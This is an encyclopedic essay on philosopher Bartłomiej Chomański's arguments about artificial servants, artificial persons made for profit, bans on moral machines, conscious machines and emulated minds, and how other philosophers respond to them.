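# Bartłomiej Chomański on the moral status of machines and the future of work

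## Chomański's work, its main terms and its method

Bartłomiej Chomański, who also publishes as Bartek Chomanski, is a philosopher at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, Poland. He writes about the ethics of artificial intelligence and digital technology. Since 2019 he has asked whether people may build machines that make moral decisions or that matter morally themselves, what the law should do about such machines, and what happens to workers if automation takes their jobs. He repeatedly takes the position that an act can be wrong even when the law should not make it a crime.

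He came to these subjects from the philosophy of mind. PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, lists his 2016 dissertation at the University of Miami, *The spatial structure of unified consciousness*. For several years he published mainly on perception. He has written on moods, on whether we experience smells as located in space, and on how a brain-damaged patient known as RM could see motion despite a severe loss of spatial awareness. With Berit Brogaard and Dimitria Gatzia, he examined three theories that tie consciousness to the integration of information. In their abstract, on the directory PhilPeople, they conclude that on current evidence integration is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness.

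Chomański's published work turned to technology in 2019, with one article on unemployment and one on artificial servants. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Western University in London, Ontario. In an interview there with the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, he described two main projects, one on who is liable for what autonomous machines do and one on the case for regulating companies such as Amazon and Twitter. He also described a third interest, in conscious, humanlike robots, which he called "very speculative AI". By late 2022 he was in Poznań. In the winter semester of 2026/27 he teaches AMUPIE's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology*, a course in English whose topics include whether AI will take all the jobs and whether robots should have rights.

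His articles on machines and work, which PhilPeople lists with the openings of their abstracts, ask the following questions.

- *Massive Technological Unemployment Without Redistribution* (2019): if automation puts masses of people out of work, will the state have to redistribute wealth on a large scale?
- *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019): is it wrong to build a machine with human-level intelligence and program it to be an obedient servant?
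- *Should Moral Machines Be Banned?* (2020): should there be a moratorium on selling machines that make moral decisions, as Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins had proposed?
- *Liability for Robots* (2021): who should answer in law for the harm an autonomous machine does, if the machine may have interests of its own?
- *Anti‐natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2021): must someone who opposes making conscious machines also oppose having children?
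- *If Robots Are People, Can They Be Made for Profit?* (from the same period, though PhilPeople gives no year): is there an acceptable way to build artificial persons commercially?
- *Legitimacy and Automated Decisions* (2022): does a government lose legitimacy when it relies on algorithms that citizens cannot see into?
- *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022): may researchers create a software copy of a brain if the resulting mind will live at other people's mercy?
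- *A Moral Bind?* (2023): can someone settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon by accepting responsibility in advance?
- *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* (2023): should it be a crime to build artificial persons who want to serve?
- *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025, with six co-authors): how well do the common reasons for dismissing the danger that AI destroys humanity hold up?

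### Agents, patients and persons

Several of these questions sound alike, and a few terms help distinguish them. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. Kicking a neighbor's car wrongs only the neighbor, while kicking the neighbor's dog also wrongs the dog. The dog is a moral patient, a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can itself act rightly or wrongly. Babies are moral patients too. An artificial moral agent is a machine built to reason about right and wrong and to act on its conclusions, and the definition doesn't require it to be a moral patient.

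A hospital program that allots scarce beds might compare patients' needs, apply a principle of fairness and refuse a doctor's request to move a friend up the queue, all without feeling anything. By the definition, it would be an artificial moral agent. But if only beings with experiences have interests, switching it off would not wrong it. An example of the opposite case is a whole brain emulation, or software copy of a brain's structure, made from a cat or a dog, which Chomański discusses in *Sims and Vulnerability*. If the copy could suffer and enjoy things, people could mistreat it. It would still not be a moral agent, because it has no idea of fairness and never will, so a ban on machines that make moral decisions would not affect it.

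An artificial person would be both a moral agent and a moral patient. In the 2023 article on prohibition, Chomański defines an artificial person as a machine with whatever it takes to have the moral status of a human being. He names rationality, consciousness, a moral character and perhaps the capacity for caring or social relations as candidates, but does not choose among them. The philosopher John Danaher gives a more concrete description in *The Ethics of Designing People* (2019), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Danaher's artificial people can suffer, think rationally, want certain futures and conceive of themselves as a single self. An artificial servant is an artificial person designed so that its strongest desire is to serve human beings.

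With this definition, Chomański can discuss what we would owe such a being without first settling what consciousness is. But readers who doubt that machines could ever be conscious will find little in these papers to change their minds. In *Sims and Vulnerability* he reports the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness may depend on the particular biological hardware of the brain. He leaves the dispute open and assumes only that emulation has enough chance of success to deserve ethical attention. His conclusions about artificial persons are therefore about what would be right if such machines existed.

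### The nonidentity problem

If artificial persons existed, could a designer harm one simply by making it the way it is? This question raises the nonidentity problem, best known from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Steve Petersen, who defends building willing servants, gives a convenient example for examining the problem in *Designing People to Serve* (2011). He imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes an artificial person to almost any specification at the push of a button.

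Suppose the machine has two buttons. The first makes Ada, who longs to do housework and will have a life she is glad to have. The second makes Bea, who has wider ambitions and would have a better life than Ada. A customer who wants a clean house presses the first. We ordinarily think that harming people means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. But if the customer had pressed the second button, Ada would not have had a better life, because Bea would have existed instead of her. Ada's life is worth living, so she can hardly complain of having it, and Bea doesn't exist to complain. Many people will still feel that the customer did something wrong, and the puzzle is to explain what it was, given that nobody is worse off.

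In his 2023 article, Chomański calls Petersen's case for harmlessness "quite convincing" but then asks what would follow if it failed. In 2019 he had charged the makers of artificial servants with manipulativeness. That objection is to the makers' character, so it does not depend on whether anyone is harmed.

The claim that the customer does not make Ada worse off depends heavily on the assumption that the two buttons make two different people. If the buttons only changed a setting in the same machine, Ada herself could have had the wider ambitions, and the customer would have made her worse off. Parents who drill a child for a single career are in this second position, since the child already exists when the drilling starts. It is much less clear which description fits a machine that gets its desires before it is first switched on.

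### Arguing from cases

Chomański takes his method from the American philosopher Michael Huemer, whose account of it he quotes at length in *Sims and Vulnerability*. In *Is There a Right to Immigrate?* (2010), Huemer explains that general theories such as utilitarianism or contractarianism are too controversial to reason from, though he does not assume that they are false. Instead, he describes a specific case about which nearly everyone has the same clear reaction, and then draws a parallel to the disputed case.

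Huemer's own example is Marvin, who is starving and sets out for a market where people will trade him bread. Sam stops him by force, and Marvin goes home and dies. Sam did not cause Marvin's hunger, yet almost everyone will say that Sam gravely wronged him. Marvin stands for would-be immigrants, the market for the United States and Sam for its government. Huemer thinks the example establishes only a presumption that keeping immigrants out by force violates their rights unless some special circumstance excuses it. Those who favor restriction must produce the excuse, and he tests each one with its own case. If they say that immigrants compete with local workers, he replies that wanting less competition would not excuse physically restraining Bob, a rival for a job, on the day of Bob's interview.

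Chomański works the same way in *Regulating Misinformation* (2024), where he argues that governments should not require social media companies to attach fact-checks and reliability labels to political content. He imagines that Massimo has been arguing with Ostinato, a conspiracy theorist whom no evidence will move. The mayor, Prepotente, orders Massimo to continue, threatening him with fines and eventually a cage. That seems unjust, and Chomański holds that a government does much the same when it forces companies to correct voters who, he argues from political psychology, mostly resemble Ostinato. He compares two rescues to test whether the order seems wrong because it is pointless or just because it involves a threat. In one, someone commandeers a boat to save a drowning swimmer. In the other, the rescuer commandeers a reliquary to calm the sea by magic. Both rescuers threaten the owner,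 but only the second seems unjustified.

The standard objection to all such arguments is that the parallel may leave out what matters. Huemer's Marvin is one man on his way to an open market, but immigrants come in large numbers, and a country may be more like a private club, which can turn people away. Kershnar (2022), in *Immigration and Collective Property*, concludes that Huemer's argument fails and that no other argument from rights makes the case for open borders. The Ostinato case raises a similar worry. Chomański stipulates that nothing will ever change Ostinato's mind, but real voters only approximate this. If fact-checks moved even a modest share of them, the order would no longer be pointless.

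A defender of an analogy can ask the critic to name the missing feature, add it to the story and see whether the verdict changes. Sometimes it does, and the conclusion has to be weakened slightly. On how many immigrants to admit, for instance, Huemer allows in a passage quoted on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2017) that it may be wise to go gradually, perhaps admitting a million more people each year and stopping if serious harm appears. Chomański considers the objection that fining a company is nothing like caging Massimo. He replies that governments policing online speech have lately ignored the distinction between companies and individuals. That may be true of some governments, but the parallel is still weak wherever a company risks only a fine.

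He has more trouble, I think it is fair to say on the critic's behalf, with a difference in speed.

In the 2023 article, Chomański compares programming a machine with shaping a young person's values. One difference is that shaping a person's values takes years, while a programmer can install values in an instant. Chomański replies by imagining the slow process sped up bit by bit. If no small increase in speed changes our moral verdict, he argues, it is hard to see why the jump to an instant should. This is uncomfortably close to the argument that removing one grain at a time never turns a heap of sand into something less than a heap. Small steps can add up, and a child who acquires values slowly has time to question them. Chomański also replies that a machine could later reflect on its values and reject them.

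Huemer concedes that critics may object to the weight he puts on common intuitions, and replies only that his premises are less controversial than the big theories. That defense works where people agree, but on machines designed to sacrifice themselves for trivial human benefits, Chomański admits that "intuitions will differ" and turns to practical arguments about where a law could draw the line. In his stories, a private person who threatens or kidnaps someone usually stands in for the state, and a reader who sees courts and police as different in kind will not accept the comparison. Chomański answers in a footnote that the punishment would look just as excessive if a police chief carried it out.

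The misinformation paper is one of his works on privacy, digital speech and Big Tech, which make up most of his recent titles and express largely the same doubts about state regulation. In *Automated Propaganda*, he and Lode Lauwaert oppose laws that require labels on AI-generated political content. In *Why the marketplace of ideas needs more markets* (2025), he proposes that platforms replace outside fact-checkers with prediction markets, in which users bet on what will turn out to be true. The newest titles on the Adam Mickiewicz University Department of Philosophy's PhilPeople page, as of June 2026, include *The challenge of regulating digital privacy*, *In Defense of Microtargeting* (with Stanislaw Wojtowicz), *Speculative risks of effectively combating misinformation* and *What's Wrong with Large-Scale Political Persuasion?* He does not oppose all government action. He accepts non-coercive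 measures against misinformation and defends a right to attention, and in a 2024 paper on privacy law he and Lauwaert take no side on whether new laws are needed, though they warn that industry may capture the regulators. He also distrusts officials in *Sims and Vulnerability*, where he would rather let emulated minds choose among competing protectors than have them depend on a single authority, because its staff would be as self-interested and ignorant as anyone else.

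## Designing artificial persons to serve people

In 2006 the philosopher Mark Walker imagined a robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000. The factory programs each nanny to want above all to look after one family's children. When switched on, it hurries to the family's house and begs for the job. In a passage that Steve Petersen quotes in *Designing People to Serve*, Walker calls the nanny a "happy slave". He accuses its makers of robbing it of autonomy, by which he means the ability to choose a plan for one's life and carry it out.

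Petersen denies that the nanny has lost anything. Everyone starts life with some desires they did not choose, such as the desire for food, and he doesn't see why it should matter whether evolution or an engineer put them there. He imagines natural selection eventually producing humans who love mathematics or art far more than we do. Nobody would call them less free than us. An engineer could in principle build an exact copy of one of them today, and it would be odd if the copy lacked a freedom the original had. Petersen requires only that a servant be able to reflect on its desires and, with effort, refuse to act on them, as Gandhi did with hunger. If a laundry robot reasoned itself out of its love of laundry, it would be wrong to make it continue. And if people stopped wearing clothes, they would still be obliged to give the robot laundry to do.

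Petersen also answers the Kantian objection that the owner treats such a robot merely as a means. He replies that the owner uses the robot to get clean shirts, but the robot also pursues an end of its own in washing them. Still, he admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that the whole idea is "ethically fishy". Chomański's *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) offers an explanation of that feeling that does not depend on the servant being any worse off.

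### The charge of manipulativeness

Chomański begins by conceding that building artificial servants might do more good than harm overall, and that the servants could be fully autonomous on some conceptions of autonomy. He supports the first point by comparing the servants to immigrants, who benefit the country that receives them, according to many economists. For autonomy, he requires that a servant be able to reflect on its motives and perhaps change them. He sets aside theories on which autonomy also depends on how someone acquired their desires.

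His argument can be put in five steps.

1. An artificial servant has human-level intelligence, rationality, a moral character and its own idea of a good life (the human-level condition), and its makers program it to be reliably willing to serve people above almost all else (the servitude condition).
2. In doing so, the makers leave it with basically one realistic career and ignore its ability to reason about the choice.
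3. People who are willing to arrange someone else's choices to that extent show manipulativeness.
4. It is wrong to act in a way that expresses this vice.
5. So it is wrong to make artificial servants.

The third step comes from Marcia Baron, who treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense. Virtuous people judge well how much to steer others, by what means and toward what ends. A manipulative person is too ready to arrange things so that others do what he or she wants. For example, a father might plan every dinner party so that his daughter meets only doctors. If she had always meant to marry a doctor, he has changed nothing in her life, but he still gives too little weight to her right to choose. Similarly, a designer can be manipulative without manipulating anyone.

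The fourth step is easier to doubt. A donor who endows a hospital to see his name on it is vain, but he doesn't act wrongly in endowing it. Chomański would answer that someone else could endow the hospital without vanity, whereas nobody can build an artificial servant without deciding for it what it will want to do with its life. This seems right, but it leaves open how bad the vice is. Baron thinks that manipulativeness is always objectionable, but that the need to prevent serious harm can sometimes justify it. A society that desperately needs nurses might accept that building artificial ones is manipulative and build them anyway.

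It is also unclear how much steering is too much. Chomański thinks it would still be manipulative to build a machine that chose a life of service in 80 cases out of 100, though he admits that any exact threshold may be arbitrary. He also reports that many of his students don't share his starting intuition and firmly support building the servants when they first encounter the question.

### Artificial persons made for profit

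Despite his objection to servants, Chomański argues in *If Robots Are People, Can They Be Made for Profit?* that a company could build artificial persons for profit without doing wrong, on certain terms. Nobody may own them, and their makers may not give them a desire to cause suffering. They must be free to change employers or stop working, and they must have a life outside work. They should also have broad abilities, especially the ability to learn, and be able to criticize their employers. The first employer pays the maker for training them. Chomański borrows this arrangement from football, where a player's first employer pays the team that trained him.

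*Prudential reasons for designing entitled chatbots* is less hopeful, arguing that it is hard to imagine a company lawfully making money from artificial persons unless we change the law or loosen our concept of a person. Chomański's scheme is one way around this, since the company would charge for the training and never sell the person. But the comparison with football is weak in one respect, because a football team trains a boy who already exists and probably already wants to play, while the maker of an artificial worker decides what the worker will want.

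The philosopher Maciej Musiał argues that the makers of such workers are manipulative too. They earn nothing unless the workers want jobs and do them well, so they have to build in some desire to work. That desire is weaker than a servant's, and the workers can acquire others. Musiał thinks this makes the makers less manipulative, but still manipulative. He can point to Chomański's own 2019 remark that designers may be manipulative even if they do not fully control a machine's psychology.

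The two papers are compatible if manipulativeness is a matter of excess, as Baron says, because a servant has one career, whereas a worker can choose among many jobs or take none. Some tension remains, because a company that needs to recover its costs would presumably want most of its workers to take jobs, and Chomański was already worried by a machine that chose service 80 times in 100. Makers could avoid this problem by adding no desire for work at all. Artificial persons would need electricity, and Musiał himself suggests that earning money is probably the best way for them to get it. They would then work for much the same reason as the rest of us, and their makers would have to bear the risk that some did not.

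If it is manipulative to give someone even a mild taste for work, then parents who raise hard-working children seem manipulative too. Musiał replies that parents can persuade and explain, which respects a child's reason, and that only those who force and order are manipulative. Designers have no such choice, because they install desires without asking or explaining. This difference is real, but it may not help his argument much, since parents also shape much of a child's character before the child can weigh an argument. It is also a little strange to accuse designers of disregarding an artificial person's capacity to reason before that capacity exists.

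Musiał concludes that designers can escape the charge only by not choosing the desires. They could build a person with no innate desires, or let an algorithm draw them at random, as long as the person could later revise the result. He exempts any desires a being must have to count as a person. People might want such unpredictable companions for the same reason they want children, to love them and perhaps be loved back. But a fair draw would have to include the desire to hurt others among the possibilities, and a designer who removed it would again be choosing the desires. Musiał allows that this choice might be justified, and he does not hold that manipulative design is always forbidden. Many readers will think the definition is too broad if it makes leaving out cruelty a vice, even an excusable one.

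### Autonomy and self-respect

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, returns to Walker's complaint that the servant loses autonomy, a complaint Chomański had been willing to give up. (PhilPeople lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Philosophical Quarterly*.) The servants Bales imagines are about as intelligent as people, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and could leave whenever they liked. They have wanted to serve from the start, so nobody has brainwashed them. They have no desires unrelated to serving.

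Bales objects that the desires of such a servant are derivative. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat. Someone who always checks what another person wants and then tries to provide it hardly governs himself. Bales compares the servant to Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. According to Bales, Chomański attributed the loss of autonomy in such cases to obsessiveness, but Bales thinks the problem is servility. The disagreement matters for Petersen's argument because, if obsessiveness were the problem, a machine obsessed with sculpture would be no freer than one obsessed with laundry.

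Unlike Petersen, Bales assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's history. In an example he takes from Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is more relaxed and doing well in her own way, until the dean hypnotizes her into a psychological twin of Ann. The two now think alike, but it is natural to say that only Ann is autonomous. If so, Petersen can't argue that an exact copy of a free person must be free. But Beth's case differs from that of a new servant, who has no earlier values for anyone to overwrite. Bales therefore adds that an outside influence is illegitimate when it shows a lack of respect for someone's agency, and that makers show this when they direct a person's desires squarely at satisfying the makers' own.

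This view is narrower than Musiał's. Musiał argued in a 2017 paper that makers impair a machine's autonomy merely by choosing its desires before it exists. Bales doubts that he would be any less autonomous if a god had designed him. He thinks it is permissible to make a machine that serves people to some extent, provided that it has plenty of other desires, which it can develop or shed. The paid workers in Chomański's scheme would probably meet this condition.

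Bales also rejects the objection that it cannot be wrong to create a servant who would otherwise not have existed (the nonidentity problem). A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom wrongs her even if he leaves her no worse off. Bales also cites Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. They act wrongly even if the child is better off alive.

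Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), object instead that a servant may lack self-respect. One of their examples is an intelligent cow that engineers have designed to want diners to eat it. The cow can talk and feel joy, and its life matters as much as the diners' lives, but it values its own life less than their dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame the people who made the cow unable to appreciate its own worth, not the cow itself. They also describe a robot butler who would gladly die to spare his owner a 1 percent chance of death.

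Bales points out that most servants would not be suicidal, so he extends the objection. He argues that even a robot that only vacuums lacks self-respect if it never treats its own value as independent of someone else's wishes. Chomański disagrees, at least about moderate cases. He thinks a servant could be kind, brave and honest, and that a passion for helping others, even an obsessive one, need not be degrading.

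### The case against a criminal ban

In his 2023 article, Chomański argues that even if one of these objections is correct and building artificial servants is wrong, the state should not make it a crime, except perhaps in extreme cases. He starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the law may punish people only to prevent harm to others. If Mill is right and the servants are not harmed, there is no case for a ban. But Chomański wants a conclusion that holds even if the servants are harmed, and even if Mill is wrong.

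He asks us to imagine a professor whose gifted student wants career advice. The professor would like an intellectual heir, so he praises graduate school and conveniently forgets the philosophy majors he knows who were happy in law or business. She trusts him completely and comes away with an overwhelming desire to be a philosopher. He has more or less dictated her life plan, and he has behaved badly. But when a man named Clancy hears of it, kidnaps the professor and locks him in a utility closet, the response seems wildly excessive. Chomański concludes that a criminal penalty would be excessive too. (He allows that some life plans are different, and that it might be right to punish someone for raising a child to be an alcoholic.)

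In a second version, the professor slips a mind-control pill into the student's water. A violent response may seem fair here, and a critic could say that programming a servant is more like giving the pill than giving the advice. Chomański replies that the pill is worse because the professor hides it and because it overrides powers of judgment that the student developed without him. The makers of a servant override nothing, because nothing exists to override before they program it. Chomański therefore prefers a third version, in which the student arrives as a freshman with no idea what she wants to do. The professor slowly instills in her a love of philosophy and a tolerance for turgid prose, then gives her the same slanted advice. This is still wrong, but it does not seem to be a matter for the police either.

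This reply depends on how engineers build the machine. Bales notes that developers who use machine learning might change a system's desires during training, which could amount to brainwashing. If the system were already a person by then, the developers would be overriding desires it already had, and the pill would be the better comparison.

Chomański then sets Mill aside and considers legal moralism, the view that the state may punish some acts for being immoral even if they harm nobody. Antony Duff, for example, thinks there can be reason to punish acts that deny someone's moral status. Chomański adapts Petersen's example of a farm family, the McDonalds, who have a son, Ronald, only so that he can work on the farm. They raise him to be obedient and to enjoy the work, though they would grudgingly let him leave. A neighbor, Denny, kidnaps Ronald to give him better parents and threatens to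 shoot the McDonalds if they interfere. In a variant, she locks the parents in her barn for a year. Chomański thinks Denny is plainly wrong, even if the parents used genetic engineering instead of education. He concludes that a moralist may have a reason to punish the McDonalds, but not a sufficient one.

Other moralists, such as Steven Wall, want the law to promote good character. In response, Chomański describes a convent where nuns raise abandoned babies to disregard their own interests. He says a critic could write books against the nuns, neighbors could refuse to deal with them, and the state could withdraw any public funding, but the critic should not break in and cage them.

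### From a kidnapper to the state

Clancy and Denny act without authority and without a trial, which is wrong regardless of how bad the original offense was. If Clancy kept an embezzler in his basement for a year, we would be appalled, but most of us would still want a court to send the embezzler to prison. Our horror at a kidnapping therefore can't show, by itself, that the state shouldn't punish the person who was kidnapped.

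Chomański is right that the professor's punishment would look no better if Clancy were a police chief, because a prison sentence for slanted career advice is absurd whoever imposes it. But then the argument depends on how serious the wrong is, and the kidnapping is irrelevant to it. The McDonalds are a less clear case. States do sometimes take children from their parents, after an investigation and a hearing. To decide whether a court should take Ronald, we would need to know more about his upbringing, and Denny's gun is not evidence about that.

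Making a servant may also be much more serious than misleading a student. The student keeps her friends and most of her tastes, and she may later change her mind. The servant's makers choose its whole character, including an urge to serve that Petersen compares to hunger and thirst, and they may make thousands like it. If the professor could shape every student in the country this thoroughly, a criminal penalty would no longer seem absurd.

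A critic might suggest that the authorities bar the professor from advising students instead of imprisoning him. Chomański imagines Clancy forbidding the professor to advise anyone again, "or else", and putting him in a cage when he ignores the order. Caging him is still excessive, so Chomański concludes that the milder penalty also fails, because it relies on a threat that nobody should carry out.

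But the same reasoning would rule out parking tickets. Caging people for parking badly would be outrageous, yet a driver who defies every fine and court order may end up in a cell. Most people still think cities may issue tickets, because by that point the court is punishing the defiance. A strict libertarian might accept the conclusion about parking, but Chomański says he wants to presuppose as little as possible about criminal law. The professor's university could also take him off advising without threatening violence. Chomański favors nonviolent remedies of this kind, and a government could use one on the makers of servants by withholding public money.

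Chomański takes more seriously the idea that the makers of artificial persons violate a right. Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which parents violate by closing off too many of a child's choices in advance. Chomański first replies that the state need not use force to protect every right. A United Nations convention gives children freedom of expression, but nobody expects the police to visit parents who say "shut up and do your homework".

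His second reply uses Feinberg's own theory. Parents shape the very person whose later wishes they are supposed to respect, so it can seem that the child will end up approving whatever they do. Feinberg answers that babies are born with temperaments and talents, and so help determine what they become. A machine's designers may have determined everything about it, and Chomański finds it much harder to see how the right to an open future could apply to such a machine. Awkwardly, makers might then owe a machine an open future if they left its temperament to chance, as Musiał suggests, but not if they fixed every detail.

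Chomański makes his one exception for extreme servility, such as that of the suicidal butler, but he doubts that legislators could draw a sensible line. If they forbade a butler who would die to avoid a 1 percent loss in his owner's welfare, they would still have to decide about one who would die to avoid a loss of 10 or 50 percent, or for a 15 percent chance of preventing nuclear war. Courts would also struggle to establish when a particular robot was programmed to sacrifice itself. He suggests a deliberately vague law against "grossly inadequate" self-respect, which different communities could interpret differently.

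But legislators often draw somewhat arbitrary lines, such as speed limits, and a programmer facing prison would surely prefer an arbitrary line to a vague one. Local standards would also encourage makers to set up wherever the rules were loosest. A stricter town could punish its own programmers, but it would still have to decide what to do with butlers who arrived from elsewhere. Since the butlers would be persons, the town could hardly confiscate them as illegal goods.

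## Whether to stop building moral and conscious machines

Nobody can build an artificial servant yet, but engineers have tried for decades to build machines that reason about right and wrong. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2018) argue that nobody has given a good reason to build such machines. They count six reasons in the literature but discuss seven, because their conclusion omits preventing harm, which has its own heading.

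- *Moral machines are inevitable.* Robots will certainly work in hospitals and armies, but a machine can work where lives are at stake without making the moral decisions there. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, only advises the human operator.
- *They will prevent harm.* Lawn mowers and elevators are dangerous too, and engineers give them guards and sensors. If the goal is safety, we should call the machines safe, not moral.
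- *Complex machines are unpredictable, so they need judgment.* We can limit where they operate instead. Nobody knows what move Google's AlphaGo will make next, but all it can do is play Go.
- *The public will trust them.* It is unclear whether people are supposed to trust the algorithm, the designer or the development process. It is also odd to promote a machine as both unpredictable and trustworthy.
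- *They will refuse immoral orders.* A car that won't start for a drunk driver could trap a woman who is fleeing a violent partner after a few drinks.
- *They will reason better than we do.* To know this, we would need an agreed standard of moral truth. People who hand over their moral decisions may also lose the skill of making them.
- *Building them will teach us about morality.* Emotion and circumstance shape how people actually reason, so we learn little about it by programming an ethical theory.

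One of the weaker replies is to limit where a machine operates. That works for a game of Go, but a driverless car is useful only if it can drive on ordinary roads, where children run after balls. Still, van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that policymakers should place a moratorium on selling robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills", though academics could continue to study them.

Even if every reply succeeded, a moratorium would not follow, because shops sell many things that nobody has a good reason to make, and we normally expect a ban to rest on some harm. In his 2020 commentary, Chomański examines the harms that might justify a ban on moral machines. One is that buyers might wrongly believe that a machine cares about them. But some people probably stake their happiness on naive self-help books, which we do not ban, and if labels mislead buyers, the state has milder remedies.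 He also doubts that we should outlaw ignition locks just because one might strand somebody in an emergency. As for the loss of moral skill, he expects that people would regard a machine as a superior reasoner only if it could explain its reasoning, which they would then have to examine. Readers already dispute philosophy professors' articles in the comments, even though the professors may reason about ethics better than the public does.

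Chomański argues for a presumption in favor of allowing sales. He draws on the freedom to choose an occupation, which John Rawls counted among the goods every citizen needs. That freedom covers people who want to build moral machines for a living. A ban meant to protect willing buyers would also be paternalistic. Chomański thinks this makes a ban harder to justify but doesn't rule it out.

The presumption is fairly weak. Governments license pharmacists despite freedom of occupation, and the charge of paternalism doesn't apply to a ban that protects bystanders, whom van Wynsberghe and Robbins also mention. But their moratorium would be easy to evade, since it covers robots *claimed* to reason ethically, and a manufacturer could stop making the claim.

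Machine ethicists have also replied. Poulsen et al. (2019) disagree among themselves about the reasons for building moral machines but agree on the value of studying them scientifically, which the moratorium would have allowed anyway. Formosa and Ryan go further, concluding that we have strong reasons to keep developing these machines responsibly.

Christian Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, is also happy for the research to continue, but he fears the effects of companies selling half-finished moral machines. He imagines a chief executive who buys a "moral replica", software that makes decisions as she would. She can now settle far more moral questions in a day, with no manager with a conscience to stop her. Herzog then imagines a "moral calculator" that advises everyone. We can check an ordinary calculator by hand,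 but people disagree about morals, so a moral calculator's mistakes would be hard to find. Busy people would stop looking for them, and their moral intuitions might gradually come to match the software's. His third worry is that people who judge machines only by their outputs will care less about intentions and character. He suggests a moratorium until regulations are ready, though he also worries that regulators would turn one moral framework into a fixed standard.

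Herzog's argument is a problem for Chomański's comparison with professors. People quarrel with a philosopher in a comment section because they enjoy it, but a manager with two hundred decisions to make by Friday has much less reason to question the software. Herzog gives no direct evidence that people would stop discussing moral questions with each other, though, and admits that this part is speculation. His definition covers any device whose moral evaluations people might act on, which already includes today's chatbots. A moratorium would now mean withdrawing products that people use, and researchers can study the effects of those products directly.

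### Conscious machines and having children

Chomański's 2020 commentary leaves out the possibility that the machines themselves could be moral patients, and he says that any case for or against them is incomplete without considering it. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, he describes the main fear, shared by Thomas Metzinger, Sander Beckers and John Basl, that researchers might accidentally create suffering on an enormous scale, through an engineering error or because they can't tell when a machine has become conscious. If they didn't know about the suffering, they couldn't stop it. Metzinger wants to ban all research on artificial consciousness, while Basl proposes milder precautions.

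In *Anti‐natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Chomański examines three arguments against creating machines that may be conscious, probably those of Metzinger, Beckers and Basl, whom he discusses together a year later. He claims that each argument, if applied consistently, would make having children at best morally problematic. Anti-natalists accept that conclusion. The best-known argument for it is David Benatar's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Since everyone who is born suffers some real harm, he concludes that it would have been better not to create them. Other anti-natalists object that nobody can consent to being born.

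Most people will not give up having children, so Chomański's comparison gives them a reason to accept conscious machines too. He adds that even anti-natalists could allow some of these machines. An obvious example is a machine that could feel pleasure but never pain, since Benatar's anti-natalist argument depends on the harm that every human life contains.

The strength of the comparison depends on the original argument. If the argument is that we may never impose a risk of terrible suffering on someone who has not agreed to it, then parents impose that risk too, knowing that some children have dreadful illnesses. But if the argument is that we would not notice the suffering, parents are in a much better position than engineers. A baby has a nervous system like theirs and cries when something hurts, and they can draw on the experience of earlier parents. An engineer who builds a new kind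 of mind has no comparable experience, and a machine might say that it is in pain only because people trained it on human writing. Parents also have only a few children, whereas a company could run a million copies of a machine before anyone noticed a mistake.

This difference matters because the fear Chomański describes is about ignorance and scale. It matters less for a faithful emulation of a human brain, which would resemble us far more closely and might be able to tell us what was wrong.

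Lang offers another way to oppose conscious machines without opposing parenthood. Lang argues that parents can reasonably expect their child to be glad, without delusion, that they created it, but that we can't expect this of a sentient machine. The condition that the gladness be undeluded matters because the makers of an artificial servant could easily program it to be glad that it exists. Lang therefore needs to explain why that gladness would be a delusion when a human being's natural attachment to life is not.

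### Emulated minds at other people's mercy

Suppose that researchers solved the problem of hidden suffering. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomański asks whether it would still be wrong to create a sim, his name for the mind that results from whole brain emulation, because of the power that other people would have over it. Anyone with access to the computer could erase the sim, alter it or secretly copy it. He takes his definition of vulnerability from Nicholas Vrousalis, who says that one person, B, is vulnerable to another, A, when three conditions hold:

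1. B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish.
2. B can get it only from A.
3. A is free to withhold it.

Chomański considers B extremely vulnerable to A when B needs something that only A can supply and A is free to refuse. He treats each condition as a matter of degree. B is less vulnerable if the thing is merely helpful, if several independent people can supply it, or if rules limit A's freedom to refuse. A sim that depends on one laboratory for electricity is highly vulnerable in all three respects. Friends and airline passengers are vulnerable too, but they usually choose to be, and most of us could survive without a particular friend. A sim never agrees to its position and might remain as dependent as a small child for its whole life, despite having an adult's mind.

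To find out when it is permissible to put someone in this position, Chomański imagines a genie who makes an offer to a man named Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but will also implant a device that can change the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. Only Balthasar will control the device. If he refuses the offer, the embryo will never develop. In the first version of the case, everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires, and Chomański thinks it is permissible to make the offer and to accept it. In the second, people are selfish and often enjoy causing pain, and he thinks it is wrong to do either. He concludes that whether it is permissible to create a vulnerable being depends largely on what other people are likely to do to it.

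Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, could reject Chomański's verdict on the first case. They think a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time, and they could say the same of the child, however good Balthasar is. Chomański discusses republicans only later, when he considers whether citizens could challenge bad policies on sims. He doubts voters would know or care enough to do so.

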